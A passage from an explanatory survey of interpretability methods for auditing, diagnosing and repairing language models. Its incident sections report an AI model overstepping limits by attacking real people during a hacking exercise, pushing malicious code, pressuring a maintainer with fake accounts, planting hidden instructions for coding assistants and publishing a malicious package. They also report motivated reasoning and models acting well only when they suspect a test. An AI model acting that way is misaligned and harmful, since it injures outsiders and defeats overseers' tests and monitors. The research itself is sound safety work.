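The same kinds of tools had helped in games with implanted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a flaw stand out because it puts content into the activations that nothing in the prompt explains. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look at the activations at the token where the answer begins and pick out any concept that doesn't appear in the conversation. In the original paper on activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The cause of the randomNum error, by contrast, was in the prompt, so nothing in the activations would have looked out of place.

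Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the results depend on how a flaw gets into a model. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method.

Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was only 10.8% when the researchers had built the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might develop. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. These models did not show the quirk less often, so the difference comes from how they learned it.

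Researchers often suggest mixing unrelated examples into the training data to make implanted flaws more realistic, but the evidence conflicts. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both. In their eight comparisons, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in the other four.

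Finding an implanted flaw is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find a natural one, especially if every test model learned its flaw in the same way. Failure is somewhat more informative, because a tool that can't find an obvious implanted flaw is unlikely to find a subtler natural one. Even the harder quirks in this study were harmless habits of models with about a billion parameters, and nobody knows how closely they resemble a hidden objective in a frontier model.

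### From search to explanation

Suppose an auditor receives the refusing model before any user has complained about it. AuditBench's results favour starting with behaviour, by having another model write a wide range of requests and looking for surprising answers. Comparing the model with an earlier version may reveal the theme of recent training, and NLA descriptions may contain something that nobody thought to ask about. At this stage, having many leads matters more than having reliable ones.

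When an auditor notices that the model refuses harmless questions about a group, the auditor needs to check whether that finding is reliable. The simplest test is to remove the group's name and run the request again several times. An NLA's reconstruction score can't replace this test, because in tests by Denamganaï it barely separated true descriptions from fluent false ones, even when the false ones contained four errors.

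Editing the prompt can show that the group's name causes the refusals, but it may not reveal whether this and other odd behaviours serve one objective. To investigate that, the auditor has to read the model's internals, and localisation makes this practical by narrowing down which activations to read. A 200-token exchange in a model with 80 layers has 16,000 activations. Describing them all with an NLA, at up to 500 tokens each, could take 8 million tokens. If patching shows that the name affects refusals mainly at ten tokens and three layers, the auditor can start with 30 descriptions, or at most 15,000 tokens.

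Patching requires a known behaviour and a pair of prompts, so it can't guide the first search. It can also lead the auditor to a layer that holds only the symptom. In the model that exploited reward models, later layers revealed individual biases, but the idea connecting them was readable only in earlier layers. So an auditor who finds several unexplained preferences at one layer should read some earlier layers before concluding that the preferences are unrelated.

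## Diagnosing the cause of unwanted behaviour

An audit can prove that a model does something it shouldn't, but the developer still has to find out why. If the cause is in the prompt, rewriting the prompt may be enough. If it is in the training data, the next model will probably have the same flaw unless someone finds the data that caused it. Developers look for causes inside the model, in its context and in its training, but so far they have often found only a partial explanation.

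### Model diffing

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

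The researchers knew which training had caused this, but not why a lesson about cars had spread to crime. They investigated with model diffing, which compares a model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that can draw out malicious answers. Pass the activations from the middle layer through an SAE with 2.1 million features, and calculate each feature's average activity in each version.
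2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these candidates. Keep those that make the original model most malicious when added and make the fine-tuned model less malicious when subtracted, at strengths that leave no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features remained.
4. Interpret the ten by reading the passages on which each is most active, with help from a language model, and by listing the output tokens that each promotes.

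Steps 1 to 3 localise features that control the behaviour, which doesn't require knowing what those features represent. Identification begins at step 4.

The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was called "toxic persona". It ranked tenth by size of change in step 2, so that ranking was only a rough guide to a feature's influence. Some evidence from outside the SAE supports the idea of a persona. When OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for giving bad advice, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

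A search for features that became more active will miss any that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports a second search, through the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. The feature whose activity fell furthest was also the most effective at restoring aligned behaviour. Adding it back brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent.

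Many of the best restoring features did little when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. Adjusting the toxic persona and similar features could both produce misaligned behaviour in the original model and correct it in the misaligned one. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of the behaviour and the restoring features as protection against it. A developer who tested only whether a feature could restore good behaviour would have missed this difference.

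The researchers used several kinds of evidence to name the top restoring feature "assistant persona". In web documents, it was most active on explanatory and instructional passages. In chats, it was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other feature was as active there. Adding the feature made answers clear and practical, while subtracting it made them whimsical. Someone who had read only the web documents would probably have called it "explanatory content" and missed its connection with the assistant's role.

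### Latent attribution

Model diffing needs an earlier or separate version of the model that doesn't show the behaviour. It can also discard the real cause in step 2, because the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start instead from a single model that sometimes behaves badly and sometimes well on the same prompt. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

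Take a prompt and a bad completion. Let L be the loss on that completion, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many other prompts, and d the feature's direction. The feature's effect is the rise in L when the part of the activation along d takes its average value:

ΔL = L(with ā · d in place of a · d) − L(unchanged)

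Measuring this for each of 2 million features would take 2 million runs, so the researchers use the same kind of straight-line approximation as attribution patching. If g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation, then

ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

They average this over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the same quantity for a good completion, and average the difference over many pairs of completions.

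Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average at some token. If g · d is −0.2 for the bad completion, the feature's score is 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would make the bad completion about a third less likely. If g · d is +0.1 for the good completion, the score is −0.2, and the same change would make the good completion about 22% more likely. The difference between the scores is 0.6.

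Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients can distinguish the two cases. The formula also gives a score of zero to a feature that is no more active than usual, even if it could have a large effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing want to find the features that did contribute to a completion, not every feature that could produce one, so they also recommend using completions the model itself wrote.

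The researchers tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of bad and good completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they took the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and the 100 whose activity differed most from their activity in a separate, well-behaved model. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

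In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution than by model diffing could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers say this is expected, because attribution estimates a feature's effect on the bad completions and model diffing does not. The steering test was still worth doing, because the attribution scores are approximations and a feature that affects 35 recorded completions might not affect new ones.

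### The "provocative" feature

The same feature ranked first in both case studies. Steering well-behaved models with it also had the strongest effect of any candidate, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Because none of this showed what the feature represents, Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined it in three other ways. The output tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the passages that activate it most as long, often emotionally charged political arguments, and the text that the model wrote under steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers called the feature "provocative", which describes the steered text better than the passages that activate the feature.

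| Task | Model diffing | Latent attribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose candidates | Features whose activity changed most after fine-tuning | Features that favoured bad completions over good ones | Where |
| Test the candidates | Steer the model from before fine-tuning and the one from after | Steer the flawed model and a well-behaved one | Where |
| Name the features | Top passages and promoted tokens | Top passages, promoted tokens and the text that steering produces | What |

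The evidence for the location is good, but it isn't obvious why a feature for incendiary rhetoric should make a model agree too readily with its users. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also describe the feature's content as "over-the-top", which fits excessive validation better, and the tokens it promotes include "utterly" and "EVERYTHING". The choice of label matters because a developer who accepted "provocative" would search the training data for angry political writing, while one who accepted "over-the-top" might also look for gushing praise.

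### From a description to the training data

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to people who had written in English. Anthropic investigated with NLAs, which describe activations in words. The descriptions showed the model treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to mistranslated examples in the training data, which had caused the problem.

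Here identification came first and guided localisation. An answer in the wrong language could have many causes, including a fault in how the model chooses its next word. The descriptions suggested that the model had a mistaken idea about the user, which gave the researchers something specific to look for in a very large collection of text. Data attribution could in principle have found the same examples by scoring their influence on the foreign-language answers, but someone would still have had to work out what was wrong with them.

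NLA descriptions contain many false details, but that matters less in a case like this, because a person who reads both languages can check whether an example is mistranslated. The case doesn't show that the NLA was necessary, because a language model can often guess the cause from a description of the symptom, as Karvonen and colleagues found with other behaviours.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access and attacked a real software project. It submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*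 (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

One simple possible explanation is that the model believed the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. The transcript shows that it called them "personas" in its reasoning. If this belief caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary and continues. The researchers created such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while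 another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

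Anthropic had already done similar replays for a different incident. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error meant there was. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The table combines results from both sets of replays.

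| Incident | What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 said | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code change | 16 signs that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | When asked, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. | It attacked in every run. |
| Malicious code change | The same 16 signs and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | – | It attacked in 3 of 25 runs. |
| Malicious package | Evidence of the real internet, just before it committed to the upload | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%. | It went ahead in about 45% of runs, with or without the evidence. |
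| Malicious package | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | – | It never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs. |
| Malicious package | A reminder of the exercise's limits, immediately before the next action | – | It stopped in 90% of runs. |
| Malicious package | The same reminder, three turns earlier | – | It stopped in 40% of runs. |

The replays count against the simple explanation. Changing what Mythos 5 said about its target had little effect on its actions, while an explicit prohibition or an unambiguous statement had a large effect. The last two rows also suggest that the model's recent activity mattered, because a few more turns of work weakened an instruction it would otherwise have obeyed. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also biased how the model interpreted new evidence.

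The same type of replay led to a different diagnosis for Claude Opus 4.7. That model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its mistaken belief therefore seems to have been part of the cause, and a warning about permission might have prevented the attack.

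### What the model was thinking

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet when it saw it out of context. Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, the model often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude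 models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

AISI's evidence came mainly from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and both may be unreliable. Anthropic also examined activations from the PyPI incident, using NLAs and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. If both tools identify the same concept, Anthropic treats this as meaningful evidence that the activations encode it. The readings weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic still trusted the written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

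The internal readings therefore added less than the replays did. But the investigation also showed the danger of relying on a model's own account. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, also missed the PyPI attack because the model's claims about a simulation were persuasive.

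### What the investigations left unexplained

Neither organisation found out why training produced a model that behaves like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, and that training in good conduct carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the information about the training process needed to test this.

Anthropic had that information but could not identify a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not increase as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning, but this does not show that a lack of such tasks originally caused it.

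It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. However, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be testing its conduct, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

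We also don't know how many other behaviours the same cause explains. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. These seem to show the same persistence in finishing a task, but similarity between behaviours is weak evidence of a common cause. Conversely, one feature can control two behaviours that seem unrelated, as the "provocative" feature does.

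### How much understanding is enough

Cases like these have changed what interpretability researchers work on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to mainly try to fully understand a model's mechanisms, and now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months. He writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which contextual factors drove its decisions. The Mythos 5 investigations needed both identification, to find out what the model was thinking, and localisation, to find the factors behind its decisions.

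One reason for urgency, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Written reasoning was the main evidence in both incident investigations, so future investigators may have to rely more on internal readings, which contributed least to those two investigations.

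Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. One of its main examples is Anthropic's investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did remarkably well on behavioural tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations.

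Researchers could discover that Sonnet 4.5's test scores were misleading without explaining how the model recognises a test. This case is the best argument for settling for partial understanding. A complete account of a large model has proved very hard to produce, and developers have to decide what to do about models they are already using. The language-switching case also supports this view, because the researchers needed to find the bad data but did not need to trace every step from that data to a reply in another language.

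But the reliability of the 8% figure depends on what the direction does. If subtracting it also weakened the model's caution, the intervention caused some of the misbehaviour. Subtracting it probably removed only part of the model's suspicion, since the researchers regarded it as a partial fix, so the true rate could be higher. Knowing more about what the direction does would help to settle this.

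Partial explanations also tend to cover the situations that researchers have already thought of. Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models before the incidents, but its pre-release tests did not show how severe they could become. None of those tests included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

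How much a developer needs to understand about the cause of unwanted behaviour depends largely on whether it can check that a fix has worked. If mistranslated training data makes a model reply in the wrong language, the developer can remove the data, retrain the model and count the replies that are still in the wrong language. But if a model may behave well only when it suspects a test, a low count of attacks could mean either that the fix worked or that the model recognised the test. To find out which, the developer has to know what the model represents about its situation and whether its behaviour depends on that.

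## Repairing a model: editing, ablation and unlearning

A developer who has diagnosed a fault can retrain the model, change some of its weights directly, or alter its activations while it runs. For the last two, the developer has to choose which weights or activations to change. In the best-studied case, correcting single facts, knowing where a model carries a fact has been almost no help in choosing where to edit, even though that choice seems to depend mainly on localisation.

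### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching for locating facts, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing them. In causal tracing, researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the numbers that encode the landmark's name. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), this noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

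ROME changes one weight matrix W in one MLP layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that receives a key k, the pattern of activity for the subject, and returns a value Wk, which holds information about that subject. Gradient descent finds a value v* that would make the model give the new answer, and ROME then sets

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the layer's inputs on ordinary text, and including it minimises the change to the layer's other outputs. Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they chose layer 6.

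Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and measured the tracing effect at each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine different layers. If p is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

An edit that raises p from 0.01 to 0.90, for example, scores about 0.90.

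Edits generally worked no better at layers with a strong tracing effect, although they should have if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers well away from the ones that ROME normally edits, but the edits succeeded anyway.

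The low correlation could partly be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

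Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

They also argue that tracing shows where activations carry a fact on the way to the output, which need not be the best place to change the model's answer. Tracing has still been useful at a coarser level, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments cover short English statements of fact in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models or more complex behaviours might give different results.

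### A successful edit at the wrong place

If changing a component produces the expected behaviour, researchers often take this as evidence that they found the right component. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a 2025 study, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads.

The study started from an existing method, inference-time intervention. The method trains a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each chosen head's output the average difference between that head's activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

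However, the comparison is biased against the random heads. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the change, so a head with an inaccurate probe also gets a poor intervention. The researchers therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best intervention they could find for each set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on which heads to change, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

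The researchers then tried 24 single heads, chosen at random. Five were as effective as the full set, and none of the five had an accurate probe. This is another case of non-uniqueness, since several locations pass the same test. The heads chosen by probing had a small advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote. Those heads may therefore play a slightly special role in what the model represents, but a developer who wants truthful answers could edit many others.

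An edit that stops the model from refusing harmless questions about a demographic group is useful whether or not it changes the original cause of the refusals. But its success doesn't show that the engineer has found that cause. To check, the engineer should compare the edit with equally well-trained edits to other parts of the model.

### Editing a known mechanism

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents the main evidence that location does matter. It found that how well an edit lasts depends greatly on how researchers choose which parts of the model to edit. Some localisation methods, such as causal tracing, look for components whose activations preserve the output. Guo and colleagues instead chose components using earlier findings about the steps by which models recall facts.

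In that account, MLP layers first look up a subject's attributes and add them to the residual stream. Later attention heads then pick out the attribute needed to answer the question. If a developer wants a model to forget which sport an athlete plays, changing the later heads might block the answer to one question but leave the sport in the residual stream, where another question could retrieve it. Changing the MLP lookup instead should keep the sport out of the residual stream, so that no question can retrieve it.

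Guo and colleagues tested this on facts about athletes and on CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than the alternatives in the study when the question or answer format changed. They were also harder to reverse by further training and had fewer side effects.

Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit works immediately after it is made, and edits to most layers pass that test. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old fact comes back, so the two results don't contradict each other. Guo and colleagues chose where to edit by what the components do, so their result supports identification as much as localisation. They also only compared edits with one another, so the best edit could last longer than the others without having removed the fact completely.

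Other work suggests caution about removing knowledge by targeting particular components. In 2024 Lo and colleagues found that models could quickly relearn a concept after researchers had pruned the neurons associated with it, partly by using other neurons with similar roles. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) describes all existing unlearning techniques as easy to reverse, for example by fine-tuning or by putting a few examples in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that methods which edit features or neurons typically assume that sensitive information is concentrated there, so they can suppress an answer without removing the information behind it. These papers show why the advantage of *Mechanistic Unlearning* over other edits may not stop someone determined to recover the knowledge, though none of them is a direct replication of that work.

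Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that erased knowledge can return partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers at the model's input. If so, a developer may edit the right mechanism in the MLPs and still leave a copy of the information in the embeddings.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

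Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from a trained model. They usually check the result by testing the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, describes the experiments. The researchers tested 23 models that had been through unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the standard test, a model picks the letter A, B, C or D, and some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen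 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

To find out how the models hid what they knew, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after unlearning. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Researchers can therefore ask both what activates the neuron and what it contributes to the output. According to 新智元, the comparison revealed two main ways of lowering the score:

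- In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test were of this kind.
- In others, the right answer seems to emerge in the middle layers, and later layers suppress it. Four methods work this way, including plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text. They strongly increase the activity of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

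The researchers could partly reverse both the damage and the suppression. In several cases, returning a few dozen of a model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some suppressed answers back in first place. Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. A model that fails the probability test may therefore still have the knowledge.

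Localisation made this discovery possible by showing which changes caused the low scores. A developer who wants to delete the facts has a harder task than the researchers, who didn't need to find every place where the model stored them. The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 puts the number between 44 and 273 for 15 of 18 test facts.

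The same neurons may also have other uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron contributes the word "John" in response to both prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed it to make the model forget the program could also damage harmless knowledge about the Bible. The neuron's automated label described only what activates it and didn't mention John, so the developer would need to examine the neuron's output to foresee the damage.

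The method is also useful for auditing. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, such as keeping a secret word. 新智元 reports that the auditor succeeded in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs, 61% when it could also steer along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

### Two models with the same outputs

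A stronger test of unlearning is to try to bring the knowledge back. In 2024 Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning had not taught the models the tested facts, so the models must have kept most of those facts through unlearning.

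*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows why testing outputs alone can't establish whether an unwanted capability has been removed from a model. In the experiment, two student models learned to imitate the outputs of a teacher that had never learned the capability. One student started from the weights of a model that had the capability, and the other from random weights. Both ended up with the same outputs as the teacher. When the researchers then taught them the capability, the first student learned it quickly, while the second took about as long as the teacher.

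According to the post, it may be impossible to remove a capability robustly and efficiently once a model has it. The alternatives are never teaching it or damaging the model enough to destroy the relevant structure, and even heavy damage may not be enough. This is a prediction about methods that nobody has invented yet, so the experiment can't prove it. But the experiment does show that two models can pass the same behavioural test and differ greatly in how easily someone could restore the capability.

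Developers could instead decide where knowledge will go before the model learns it, so that they would not have to find it afterwards. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described GRAM, a training method that puts dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, in separate modules that can be switched off. Anthropic has not tried GRAM at the scale of its largest models, and has measured only how well the models predict text. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

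### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Some repairs depend on knowing what a component represents. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced one called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The toxicity probe had the same problem, because its training data always paired abuse with the name of a group.

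The researchers assumed that they had no biographies of female professors or male nurses with which to correct the classifier. SHIFT works as follows:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers, using a gradient approximation to patching. This leaves a list short enough for a person to read.
2. Have a person examine each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. A feature for "she" and "her" is irrelevant to someone's profession, while one for hospitals may be relevant.
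3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

The table shows the results on a balanced set of biographies, which included female professors and male nurses. The last column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer predicts the answers.

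| Classifier | Profession right | Answer matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Localisation alone could not have produced this result, because features for gender and profession both affected the original classifier's answers. Removing all the influential features would have left the classifier with little information on which to base its answers. A person had to identify which features represented the wrong concept.

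The last row shows that ordinary training on balanced data does equally well, without anyone having to read features. So SHIFT is valuable when a developer can say which concept a model shouldn't use but has no examples that separate it from the right one. It also depends on accurate labels. The test used a small model with a bias the researchers had planted, and a person looking for signs of gender will recognise them more easily than an unexpected cue.

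Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues take a similar approach to knowledge stored in a model's weights. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), they use interpretability techniques to find the features that encode a concept and remove them from the parameters. In experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this lowered accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7%. The method was only modestly better than the best earlier methods at removing the concept, but it was up to 31% better at sparing other knowledge and up to 38% better at resisting attempts to recover the concept. So knowing what the features represent seems to help most with precision and durability.

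### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

A developer who can foresee that a model will learn unwanted behaviour may be able to prevent it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They look for directions in activation space that represent unwanted concepts, and during fine-tuning they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions, as in amnesic probing. The model therefore has to learn the task without using those concepts. After fine-tuning, it runs without ablation.

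In one test, the researchers tried to prevent emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. They took SAE features and the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the activations, then examined texts that activated each one to identify unwanted concepts. Ablating these concepts reduced misaligned answers by a factor of about ten, without making the model worse at the task it was training on. They didn't have to change the training data or add examples of good answers to other questions.

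The method requires researchers to identify the directions that represent unwanted concepts before the repair begins. If they choose a direction that the coding task depends on, the model might not learn the task. If they miss an unwanted concept, or the model also represents it along another direction, the model could still learn to use it. A tenfold reduction is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing harmful.

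### Choosing a repair

The best choice of repair depends on what the developer wants to change and on which tests are available.

| Goal | Where | What | Is a behavioural test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one answer | A few candidate layers are enough | Not needed | Usually, if it includes paraphrases and related facts |
| Control a behaviour while the model runs | Any place where the intervention works | Helps to predict side effects | Yes, for the kinds of input tested |
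| Stop a classifier from using a cue | Narrows down the features to read | Needed if no data separate the cue from the right concept | Yes, if such data exist |
| Keep fine-tuning from teaching an unwanted concept | Needed to ablate the concept | Needed to choose the concept | Only for behaviours the developer thought to test |
| Make dangerous knowledge unrecoverable | Needed for every usable copy, unless training kept the knowledge out | Needed to spare harmless knowledge | No; the test must include attempts to recover the knowledge |

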